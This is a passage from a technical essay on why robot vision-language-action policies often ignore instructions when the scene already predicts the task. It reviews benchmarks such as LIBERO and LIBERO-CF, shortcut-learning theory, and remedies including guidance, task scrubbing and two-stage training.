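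A single conflict case also fills only one of the two missing combinations. The 500 demonstrations have about a 5% chance of including both a request for the drawer in scene A and a request for the cup in scene B. With more scenes, the gaps are harder to fill. If there are ten scenes and ten instructions, with one usual instruction per scene, 500 demonstrations at δ = 1% contain five conflict cases on average, which can cover at most five of the 90 unusual combinations.

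Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish failures in the population from failures in the sample. Deterministic positivity fails if a combination can't occur, or practically can't, so no amount of data would show what happens there. Stochastic positivity fails if the combination can occur but the sample doesn't contain it. In their example, all 15 people in one group received a treatment. Perhaps nobody in that group could have gone without it, or perhaps each person had a 1% chance of going without it and none of the 15 did. The data are the same either way. With a 1% chance each, the probability that all 15 would be treated is 86%, so the second possibility doesn't require bad luck, although they call it unlucky.

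A larger sample helps only if the combination can occur. Even then, it may not be enough when the inputs are continuous, because exact values rarely repeat. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a robot can learn from a conflict case only by treating other images as similar to the one in that case.

This requires assumptions about how the inputs work together. Zivich and colleagues fill their empty cell with a statistical model in which two personal characteristics affect the chance of treatment with no interaction between them. The corresponding assumption for a robot is that "open the drawer" means the same thing in every scene. If a policy has this assumption built in or has acquired it from earlier training, a few conflict cases in one scene can teach it how to respond in others, which they can't do if the policy is free to learn a separate rule for each scene.

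More flexible learning methods still need assumptions. Zivich and colleagues consider a random forest, a method that divides the data into small groups, and its result depends on the minimum group size. Its estimates are close to those of the simpler model when each group must have at least ten people, but with a minimum of five it can treat the missing combination as impossible.

A model may fail to learn to use the goal even when its training data includes conflict cases. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a classification problem that resembles the kitchen with δ = 10%. One feature always determined the correct label, as a reliable instruction would. Another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label in 90% of cases, as the scene would. The remaining 298 features were random noise. They trained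 a linear classifier on 1,000 examples by gradient descent on log loss, then tested it on data in which the larger feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The classifier got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It had relied on the larger feature for the usual cases and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. In new conflict cases, it was right only about 30% of the time.

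The classifier's final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, while a classifier that used only the larger feature would have had a loss of at least about 0.325 nats. The low loss didn't show that the classifier had learned to use the reliable feature, because it could have used the many noise features to memorize the training examples. The same optimal predictor was correct in both training and testing, but the training procedure didn't find it.

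### A cost on using the goal

Neglect can also become optimal because the designer changes the objective. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents by reward to find their way through mazes and sets of rooms, but subtracted a charge for using the goal:

E[r] − β I(A;G|S)

Here r is the reward, and β is the penalty per nat of goal information. The penalty measures how far the agent's behavior departs, on average, from a default policy, which is its behavior in each state averaged over goals. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar, this objective gives the agent reason to use its goal at the junction and rely on habit everywhere else.

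The penalty was meant to teach agents habits useful for many goals, and it worked. In one test, agents learned to find an object among small rooms and then had to find one among larger rooms. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a standard goal-conditioned agent and 44% for an agent with the same architecture but no penalty.

For the kitchen robot, suppose that the right task earns one point and that the default policy reflects how often each instruction occurs in each scene. Ignoring the instruction is then optimal for the penalized objective once

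β ≥ 1 / ln((1−δ)/δ)

At δ = 1%, the threshold is a penalty of about 0.22 per nat. When the robot does the usual task 99% of the time, departing from it uses about 4.6 nats, so a penalty of 0.22 per nat cancels the one point the robot would gain by obeying. At δ = 10%, the threshold rises to about 0.46, and if half the cases are conflicts, no penalty is high enough to make ignoring the goal optimal. Below the threshold, the best policy obeys some unusual requests and ignores others.

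The threshold is different for imitation. Goyal and colleagues note that replacing the reward with the information that the agent's action provides about the correct action turns their objective into the information bottleneck, an established form of supervised learning. In the kitchen, each nat of information about the instruction is then also a nat of information about the correct action, so ignoring the instruction is better only if β is above 1, however rare the conflict cases are.

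Goyal and colleagues compare their agents to a driver who habitually turns at a familiar intersection on the way to work. The driver has to override this habit when the same intersection lies on the way to a less routine destination. A driver who rarely goes anywhere but work loses little by never learning to do so, and if attention takes enough effort, never learning is the best policy on average.

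Under exact coupling, the ideal penalty, I(A;G|S), is zero for both an obedient policy and a goal-blind one, because the scene already determines the instruction. But Goyal and colleagues couldn't easily compute this quantity, so they penalized a slightly different one. Their agent first converts the state and the goal into an internal code, and it is penalized whenever the distribution of that code departs from a fixed bell curve. A kitchen robot trained this way would have to vary its code with the instruction in order to obey, and would be penalized for doing so even when the instruction was redundant. A goal-blind robot could keep its code at the fixed distribution and choose its actions from the scene alone, so it would score strictly better than the goal-reading robot instead of tying with it.

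## What robot policies do when instruction and scene disagree

If every training scene comes with its usual instruction, a robot policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that uses it. To find out which kind of policy training produces, researchers have trained policies without instructions, blanked the instructions of policies trained with them, and given trained policies a different instruction in an unchanged scene, which is the only one of these tests that makes the instruction and scene disagree.

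Many of these tests use LIBERO, whose tasks come in suites of ten. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial, the arrangement of the objects identifies the task. According to Lian and colleagues, each scene in LIBERO-Long also has only one task.

### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on camera images alone and compared it with the same model trained normally. In the table below, RoboCasa simulates kitchen tasks, and SimplerEnv is a simulator for testing policies trained on real-robot data.

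| Test | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | 55.2% | near 0% |

On LIBERO, the vision-only model did almost as well as the model given instructions wherever the scene reveals the task, although it scored six to eight points lower on two of the suites. On LIBERO-Goal, it did about as well as a robot that picks one of the ten tasks at random. So an instruction that is predictable from the scene can do little to improve a robot's success rate, just as it can do little to reduce its training loss.

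The RoboCasa average is harder to interpret, because a three-point gap could be chance with 1,200 trials per model and because averaging obscures larger differences on some tasks. On the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, success was 58.5% with instructions and 42.0% without. On the six that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, it was 50.3% with instructions and 54.0% without.

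Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, measured how well the scene identifies the task. Their small, 49-million-parameter policy includes a classifier that predicts the task from the policy's internal representation of the images. When they trained the policy without language, its success rate fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal and by at most 11.2 points on the other suites. The classifier's accuracy was close to the policy's success rate on every suite, including LIBERO-Goal, where it was 8.6%.

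They computed this accuracy on the first frame of each test episode, before the arm had moved and could reveal the target. Because these were test episodes, the classifier couldn't identify the task just by memorizing the training demonstrations. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, it identified the task without any instruction more than 99.9% of the time. Removing language on this benchmark raised success from 75.8% to 78.5% in standard scenes, and by a similar amount in randomized ones. Increases this small may not mean much, because they trained with a single random seed.

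Lian and colleagues tested the two models they had trained on real-robot data from BridgeDataV2 and Fractal in SimplerEnv, where the simulated scenes look different from the real ones. The vision-only model failed almost completely, while the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of trials. Lian and colleagues treat the vision-only model's failure as the key evidence that VLAs take a visual shortcut. This failure shows that the visual cues the model had learned were of little use in simulation. But if the ordinary model had learned to ignore its instructions, it should have failed too, so its success suggests that it did use language.

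Training with instructions may instead have given the ordinary model better visual features, after which it could have done without the instructions. Blanking its instructions on SimplerEnv would show which explanation is right. In either case, the success rate of a model that never received instructions shows how much can be predicted from the scene, and so how much an ordinary model *could* ignore its instructions, but not how much it does.

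### Blank instructions

Fang and colleagues tested three VLAs using the weights their developers had released for LIBERO, and blanked the instructions only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning method, and π0.5 is a successor to π0, trained on a broader mix of data. With instructions, all three succeeded in at least 85% of trials on every suite. The table gives their success rates without instructions.

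| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT did as well on LIBERO-Object without instructions as with them, as a goal-blind policy would. But π0 without instructions succeeded in only about a quarter of the trials on that suite, even though the images contain enough information for a vision-only model to get nearly all of them right.

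This drop could mean that π0 relies on its instructions, or that an empty instruction disrupts it because it is an unfamiliar kind of input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, the computations that generate actions responded strongly to an empty instruction, but comparatively little to an instruction naming an object that wasn't there. So a policy can react to a missing instruction even if the meaning of instructions has little effect on it.

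Success with a blank instruction is also ambiguous, because a policy might do the scene's usual task when it has no instruction but still follow an instruction to do something else.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, degraded the instructions in steps, from paraphrases to gibberish to no instruction at all. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT responded to gibberish by carrying out one default task, such as turning on the stove. This explains why success rates there settle near 10%, since the default is the right task about one time in ten.

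### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF (CF for "counterfactual"), a benchmark that keeps the layouts of LIBERO scenes but gives the robot other instructions it could carry out there. Of its 50 tasks, 15 have targets that had only been background objects, 10 have a different target object, 10 are longer tasks with new targets, and 15 involve objects absent from fine-tuning. Each policy gets 50 trials per task.

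The benchmark counts a trial as *faithful grounding* if the gripper touches the object named in the new instruction, and as *biased grounding* if it touches the object from the scene's original task. The gripper can touch both objects in one trial, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

Scoring both tasks helps to distinguish a policy that ignores the instruction from one that uses it but fails to complete the task. For example, one version of Chen and colleagues' compact policy completed only 37.0% of its LIBERO-Goal trials, although its classifier named the task correctly every time when the instruction was available. The success rate alone would have made it look as if the instruction had no effect.

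The LIBERO-CF results below are averaged over its four suites. X-VLA is a smaller VLA that Fang and colleagues tested alongside the main three.

| Model | Faithful grounding | Biased grounding | Completed new task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

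These policies usually did something sensible, but not the task they were instructed to do. The exception was X-VLA on the longer tasks, which completed the new task in 47.6% of trials and the original one in 9.1%.

The table also casts doubt on the blank-instruction test as a measure of how much a policy depends on its instructions. When told to do something new, π0 and π0.5 went to the original object about equally often. With blank instructions, however, π0's average success rate was 18.5% and π0.5's was 51.7%, which made π0 seem far more dependent on its instructions. Much of π0's drop was probably a reaction to the empty input itself.

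Later experiments found similar results. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on the suite with unfamiliar objects and measured 6.5% success, close to Fang and colleagues' 6.9%. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) swapped the target object in LIBERO-Object and tested four recent policies, which still went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

#### Removing the habitual object

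To test whether the policies were unable to carry out the new instructions, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from the scenes in which the new target had been part of the background, and kept the instructions the same. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, faithful grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%.

So in many of the earlier failures, the robot was able to do what the instruction asked but went to the familiar object instead. Part of the improvement could be due to chance, however, because a robot that reaches for objects at random is more likely to touch the right one when there is one fewer on the table. Removing some other object instead would be a useful control.

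#### One policy, two kinds of scene

Xie and Alanwar gave a robot the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene, and checked which task it completed. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the original task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of trials. On LIBERO-Object, where the scene does reveal it, the policy completed the new task in 0% to 1% of trials and the original task in 97% to 100%.

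A single policy trained on all the suites gave nearly the same result as the separate policies trained on each suite, scoring 98% on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object. The same network can therefore follow the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another. We would expect this if a policy learns to use the instruction only where it helps predict the action.

However, the 97% shows only that the policy could choose among tasks it had practiced in a scene, not that it would follow an unpracticed instruction there. Demonstrators performed all ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so each of these instructions had occurred there in training. In LIBERO-Object, the combination of scene and instruction was new. Xie and Alanwar cite earlier work in which policies failed to follow instructions they hadn't practiced in a scene.

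π0.5 behaved differently. On LIBERO-Goal it also completed the new task in 97% of trials, but on LIBERO-Object it completed the new task in 28%, the original in 30%, and neither in 42%. The instruction was strong enough to disturb its usual behavior, but often not strong enough to redirect it. The exact rates depend on the details of the test, since on LIBERO-CF's object tasks π0.5 completed the new task in only 5.8% of trials and the original in 66.8%.

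The table below compares the three test designs on the two suites. The first three rows show success on the original task, and the last two on the new one.

| Test | Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without instructions | Lian and colleagues' model | 99.6% | 9.8% |
| Instruction blanked | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| Instruction blanked | π0.5 | 56.6% | 10.2% |
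| Instruction changed | OpenVLA-OFT | 0–1% | 97% |
| Instruction changed | π0.5 | 28% | 97% |

All the tests suggest that the scene is enough for OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Object and that the policy uses nothing else. For π0.5, the tests support different conclusions. Training without instructions shows that a policy could ignore them in LIBERO-Object and still succeed, while blanking them shows that π0.5 doesn't ignore them entirely. Changing the instruction is the only test that shows how often π0.5 does what a user asks.

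### Amplifying the instruction

If an instruction moves a policy's actions in the right direction but not far enough, we might be able to exaggerate its effect. This is the idea behind counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues adapted from a technique for image generators. At each step they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and then combine them:

a = a_blind + ω (a_full − a_blind)

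Here a_full is the action predicted with the instruction, a_blind is the action predicted without it, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1, the result is the policy's ordinary action.

Suppose the kitchen robot is in scene A and the user asks for the drawer. Let −1 mean a movement toward the cup and +1 a movement toward the drawer. Without the instruction, the robot would move by −0.8. With it, the robot moves by −0.2, so the instruction has an effect, but the robot still heads for the cup. At ω = 1.5, the movement becomes +0.1, and at ω = 3 it becomes +1. If the robot were completely goal-blind, a_full and a_blind would be equal and no value of ω would help.

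The simplest version computes a_blind by running the same policy with a blank instruction. For π0.5, this raised faithful grounding on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 40.5%. Using a separately trained vision-only model for a_blind raised faithful grounding further, to 46.3%, and raised completion of the new task from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT gained much less, completing only 2.1% of the new tasks even with ω = 3, which fits the other evidence that it barely responds to new instructions in these scenes.

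Guidance did more to stop robots from doing the original task than to help them complete the new one. Using the vision-only model for guidance lowered π0.5's completion rate by 24.7 points on the original task and raised it by 8.5 points on the new one. Fang and colleagues also found that too much guidance makes the robot's movements less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar objects, none of three guidance methods raised π0.5's success rate above 11%.

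*AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from a small test in which only the word "left" or "right" changed. When the instruction conflicted with the usual side, the robot placed the object on the requested side in 27.4% of completed placements. Guidance raised this to 50.3%, still only about chance, and raised the failure rate on ordinary instructions from 1% to 10%.

Image generators often get the equivalent of a_blind by omitting the text prompt from some training examples, so that one model learns to work with and without it. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, its faithful grounding in the scenes with background targets fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with guidance. This is probably because each example with a blank instruction trains the policy to infer the task from the scene, which is what guidance is meant to counteract.

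### A few demonstrations of the unusual task

Fang and colleagues repeated their tests with a real robot arm. For most scenes, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives, then tried each instruction ten times.

In one scene, the usual task was to pick up the middle of three identical cups. When the instruction asked for the left cup, the robot went to the middle cup in eight of ten trials and picked it up each time. In another scene, the usual target was a can of Coke, but when the instruction asked for Sprite or Fanta, the robot went to the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. So a single demonstration was sometimes enough. The policy may already have been better at distinguishing brands than positions.

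The robot could also repeat the order or length of a task it had learned, despite a different instruction. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often placed the apple first even when told to start with the banana. When the instruction included only the apple, it frequently added the banana too.

For four of the unusual tasks, Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations. The totals below are over all four tasks.

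| Demonstrations of each unusual task | Unusual tasks as a share of the scene's demonstrations | Success of π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 9% | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 17% | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The trend is large, though it comes from few trials. In the middle row, 9% of a scene's demonstrations are conflict cases, so ignoring the instruction isn't optimal even in training. The policy still failed on most of the unusual tasks, perhaps because it had memorized the exceptions, or because one demonstration wasn't enough to teach it the movement.

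More demonstrations of the usual task wouldn't fill this gap. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) note in *PerturBot* that more data of the same kind can raise a policy's success while leaving its shortcuts intact. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) describes a related danger, in which fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations with a narrow range of tasks can cause a policy to lose some of its ability to follow varied instructions.

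### Policies that keep reading the instruction

*MESA* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the objects and their positions vary so much that the scene doesn't reveal the task. π0.5 depends on instructions in this benchmark, although it often ignores new ones in LIBERO-Object. When the instructions were chosen at random, its success rate dropped sharply, and it succeeded only when it happened to guess the right task.

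*π0.7* (2026) reports conflict tests of a newer model in the same series. In its training data, robots clearing a table always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin, and they moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. Testers asked for the reverse in both cases, and the model did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6. But π0.7 had also trained on a broad mix of robots, homes, human videos and failed attempts, with much more detailed prompts. Any of these changes could have contributed, so the result doesn't show that breaking the link between scenes and instructions caused the improvement.

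A policy can also rely too much on the instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) identifies two types of VLA in which a familiar instruction triggers the movement paired with it in training, even when the scene has changed and requires a different one. This is the same problem with the inputs reversed. If each instruction always goes with one movement in the training data, a policy can fit the data while making little use of the scene.

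#### Exact coupling, different results

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran an experiment close to the kitchen example. They trained several VLAs on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so the angle always revealed the task. They then paired each instruction with the other task's angle. The table shows what the policies did in these conflict cases when the two angles were furthest apart, averaged over three training runs.

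| Policy | Went for the task that matched the camera angle | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% |

SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA than π0, never went for the wrong bowl. But it also rarely completed the right task, compared with a 62% success rate on the usual combinations, so the unfamiliar combination still disrupted its movements. SmolVLA did follow visual cues in 27.5% of conflict cases when Gerigk and colleagues trained it on a real robot with both the cup's color and the background tied to the task.

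All of these policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain the differences. Architecture doesn't fully explain them either, since the SmolVLA variant's 45% is an average over runs that differed only in their random seeds, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

Gerigk and colleagues then added "task scrubbing" to the training. It trains a classifier to recognize the task from the policy's visual features, while training the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. This keeps the features shifting, so the instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task. Scrubbing raised π0's success rate in the conflict cases from 0% to 48%. Tests on only the usual combinations would not have shown this improvement, because π0 succeeded in 70% of those trials without scrubbing and 69% with it.

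#### A visual cue that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar provide the most direct evidence that a policy can still use a predictable instruction. In the original LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, only the instruction identifies the task. They added a small colored square to the corner of every image, with a different color for each of the ten tasks. The image then identified the task too, so a policy could have reached the lowest possible loss without using the instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenVLA on these images and another on the originals.

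When the instruction and the square disagreed, the first copy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the copy that had never seen the squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the first copy completed the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of trials, so it had learned almost nothing from the square's color.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this result to OpenVLA having already learned to use instructions before fine-tuning. It could therefore quickly fit the demonstrations using the instructions, which left little error for the squares to reduce. They suggest that in LIBERO-Object the layout has the advantage, because the vision encoder already represents it. However, they tested only one small, artificial cue and fine-tuned only a restricted part of the network. A more conspicuous cue or longer training might have given a different result.

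## Whether the neglect is a failure of optimization

Robots that trained on the same demonstrations have behaved very differently in conflict cases, so something besides the data must matter. Whether this undermines the claim that neglect is no fault of the optimizer depends on what counts as a fault. There are three possibilities:

1. Training is unfinished. It stops while a lower loss is still attainable, and the policy would have learned to use the goal if training had continued.
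2. Training breaks a tie. It reaches the minimum, but several policies share that minimum (four, in the kitchen), and the method's inductive bias favors the goal-blind one.
3. Training memorizes the exceptions. It fits the rare conflict cases by recognizing those particular examples, and the policy never learns to read the goal in general.

These leave different traces in the loss:

| | Loss on the training examples | Loss on new examples of the same kind |
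|---|---|---|
| Unfinished training | above the minimum | above the minimum |
| Tie-breaking | at the minimum | at the minimum |
| Memorized exceptions | at the minimum | above the minimum |

The goal-blind policy is optimal only when there is a tie. In the other two cases, another policy does better on the training distribution, but training didn't find it.

### Unfinished training

Suppose the kitchen robot trains on log loss, and its preference for one task over the other is the sum of two scores, one for the scene and one for the instruction. On each example, the gradient toward using the instruction more then equals the probability the robot still assigns to the wrong task. That probability starts at 0.5.

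Suppose 1% of the demonstrations are conflict cases and the robot learns the scene first. When it reaches the best goal-blind policy, it gives the wrong task a probability of 0.01 on the usual examples and 0.99 on the conflict cases. The average over all demonstrations is about 0.02, so the pull toward the instruction is 25 times weaker than at the start. With 0.1% conflict cases, the pull is 250 times weaker.

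The pull toward using the instruction is weak but not zero, so training eventually moves past the goal-blind policy. If training stops before then, more optimization would help. Under exact coupling, however, the pull disappears along with the loss, and training longer does nothing further to make the robot use the instruction.

Some evidence suggests that real training gets past this stage when the instruction is useful. On real-robot data, Lian and colleagues' ordinary model reached a clearly lower loss than the same model without instructions. But in other cases, a model can train for a very long time, reach almost zero loss, and still rely on the wrong input.

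### Memorized exceptions

In 2023, Puli and colleagues challenged a common explanation of shortcut learning, that models use shortcuts because shortcuts improve prediction on the training distribution. This can't fully explain shortcut learning when another feature already determines the label. In a standard collection of celebrity photographs, for example, hair color determines whether the label is "blond". The person's gender adds no information once the hair color is known, so the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores it. Networks trained on these photographs use gender anyway.

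The same problem appeared in the linear task described earlier. The classifier relied on the shortcut, a feature that was right only 90% of the time but was ten times larger than the stable feature, which was always right. It used noise to memorize the exceptions. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, with almost no training loss left, it did worse than chance when the shortcut was usually wrong, which rules out unfinished training as the cause.

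The classifier wasn't optimal for new data of the original kind either. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30% of those where it didn't, which is about 84% overall in the original nine-to-one mix. Following the shortcut alone would have given 90%, and using the stable feature 100%.

#### Why the shortcut is cheap

The explanation depends on the margin, which is the classifier's score in favor of the correct label. It is positive if the answer is right and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The log loss on an example is

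ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. So even after the model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

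A simplified setting shows how easy the shortcut can be. Suppose the training data contain only one conflict case, with noise unrelated to the noise in any other example.

- Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1.
- Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1, because the feature is ten times larger. This costs 0.01 and gives every usual example a margin of 1, but it gives the conflict case a margin of −1.
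- To repair the conflict case, the noise weights have to raise its margin by 2. The squares of its 298 noise values add up to about 298, so the cheapest way to do this costs 4/298, or about 0.013.

The shortcut and the memorized exception together incur a penalty of about 0.023, less than a fortieth of the penalty for using the feature that is always right.

Each additional exception requires more memorization, so the advantage shrinks as conflict cases become more common. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough training examples, the max-margin classifier almost always depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, provided that fewer than a tenth of the examples are conflict cases, there are enough noise features to memorize them, and the shortcut is large enough. Their experiment is at the edge of this range, since about 100 of its 1,000 examples are conflict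 cases. The result doesn't require the model to have more parameters than examples, a condition many researchers had considered one of the causes of shortcut learning.

#### Equal margins as a remedy

In the task Puli and colleagues study, a classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. They prove that if there are fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with equal margins on all the training examples must also use only the stable feature. They therefore changed the loss to penalize margins beyond some point instead of rewarding them. One version adds a penalty proportional to the square of the classifier's score.

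In the linear task, a loss of this kind brought test accuracy close to 100%. The paper also tests four such losses on three standard datasets, measuring accuracy on the group where each model did worst, such as images of birds against misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | Ordinary log loss | Four losses that limit margins |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
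| CivilComments (online comments) | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These are averages over only two training runs. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of standard training also varied by more than 20 points with two ordinary settings, the learning rate and the weight decay, which keeps weights small. The data were the same in every case, so a designer who blamed the dataset alone would have missed an improvement that only required changing these settings.

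### From labels to goals

In a kitchen where 10% of the requests are unusual, the instruction corresponds to the stable feature and the scene to the shortcut. Camera images contain many incidental details, such as a shadow on the table or the exact position of the cup, so the robot can learn to follow the scene and use these details to recognize the unusual requests.

The theorem requires at least one conflict case, however, and under exact coupling there are none. The scene then determines the right action as reliably as the instruction does, and nothing in the data makes one of them the "stable" feature. We can still calculate which solution the same bias would favor. Leaving noise aside, the two weights have to satisfy

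10·w_scene + w_instruction = 1

with the smallest possible sum of squares. The solution has w_scene ten times as large as w_instruction. Since the scene feature is also ten times larger, it contributes 100 times as much to the decision, and in a conflict case it wins easily.

But if the instruction had been the larger feature, the network would have favored it by the same factor. The bias is toward whichever input the network already represents more strongly. This would fit Xie and Alanwar's finding that OpenVLA kept following its instructions when a colored square in the image identified the task just as well. Puli and colleagues assumed the factor of ten to reflect the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. In a robot policy, the relative strength of scene and instruction depends on the network and its earlier training.

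The choice of loss also limits the comparison. The theorem covers log loss and others that shrink exponentially as margins grow, but many VLAs train on forms of squared error. Squared error penalizes a score that overshoots, so in the linear task its minimum has equal margins and uses only the stable feature. If a robot trained this way fails to learn from rare conflict cases, a preference for large margins can't be the reason. Under exact coupling, however, where solutions tie, gradient descent on squared error reaches the same 100-to-1 split if all the weights start at zero.

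Finally, an instruction alone rarely determines a movement. The robot has to look at the scene to find the cup, so a remedy that made it ignore the scene would be useless. The robot needs to take the task from the instruction and use the image only to decide how to move.

### Two ways to connect a command

Codevilla and colleagues addressed a similar worry by changing the network's structure. In their simpler design, a small module processes the command like any other input, and the later layers receive the result alongside the features from the camera image. Those layers can give the command little or no weight.

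In the other design, all commands share the layers that process the image, but each command has its own final layers, or branch. The command selects which branch drives the car.

| Design | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Turns missed by a model truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command as ordinary input | 78% | 52% | 11.1% |
| Branches | 88% | 64% | 0% |

Each town had 50 trips, so the differences amount to five trips in one town and six in the other. The simpler network also drove farther between infractions in both towns. It can't have ignored its commands most of the time, because a network without commands completed only 20% of the trips in the training town.

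Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019), in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, found a larger difference with the same dataset. They say that a command given as ordinary input often has no effect on the trained network. Their network with this design completed 56% of trips in the training town and 32% in the new one, compared with 73% and 54% for their branched network. They also found that the published code for the branched network included handwritten rules that adjusted its driving, which raised its results to 84% and 61%.

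Their own network had neither branches nor such rules. They trained it to model the driver's command and action together, with a hidden variable for the rest of the driver's state of mind, and it completed 88% and 71%. So the demonstrations were good enough for an unbranched network to learn from. Some of the improvement has nothing to do with commands, though. In the training town, the car drove 6.80 km between infractions, up from 0.76 km with the ordinary-input design, so it was also much better at staying on the road.

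At a junction, the command gives information that the image doesn't, and Codevilla and colleagues included each command equally often in every training batch. A network that ignored the command would therefore have had a higher loss than necessary, so a tie in loss can't explain any neglect in these experiments. Either training was unfinished or the network memorized particular junctions, and the success rates don't show which.

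Branches would also help with a tie, but for a different reason. If the kitchen robot had one branch per instruction, the drawer branch would train only in scene B and would never learn to fetch a cup. If asked for the drawer in scene A, the robot would be unlikely to fetch the cup, although it might not find the drawer either. Under exact coupling, this design has the same minimum loss as the simpler one, but the goal-blind solution is harder to reach because each branch would have to learn a task it isn't trained on. Wang and colleagues point out that branching doesn't scale to large numbers of commands, which makes it impractical for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

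### Same demonstrations, different training

If changing the training method makes a policy follow its instructions while the demonstrations stay the same, the demonstrations alone didn't cause the neglect. Three robotics papers provide evidence of this kind, although each changes more than one thing.

#### Learning to move before learning to listen

Xu et al. (2025) trained an image-only policy on half of the data, froze it, and introduced the instruction only in a second stage, which used the other half. The frozen policy hadn't seen those demonstrations, so it couldn't have memorized them.

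A version of their policy trained in the standard single stage performed worse in every setting. It couldn't reliably follow instructions even for objects it had seen in training. These tests used the pick-and-place set, which has random targets, so ignoring the instruction was far from optimal, and the single-stage policy failed to learn a behavior that its training data rewarded.

A narrower comparison in the same paper gives a weaker result. One variant used single-stage training, with the classifier-free guidance that image generators use, only for the part of the policy that moves an object after grasping it. This variant and the two-stage policy both succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects. The largest difference was with an unfamiliar container, where the variant succeeded in 48% of trials and the two-stage policy in 60%.

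In *APT*, Xu and colleagues ran a fuller test on a similar pick-and-place benchmark. They suspected that the network that generates actions quickly learns visual shortcuts because it starts from random values, and that its gradients then disrupt the pretrained vision-language model. To separate these effects, they trained versions with and without a first stage on images alone, and with and without blocking the action network's gradients from reaching the vision-language model.

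| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, with barrier | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, with barrier | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Two stages, no barrier | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

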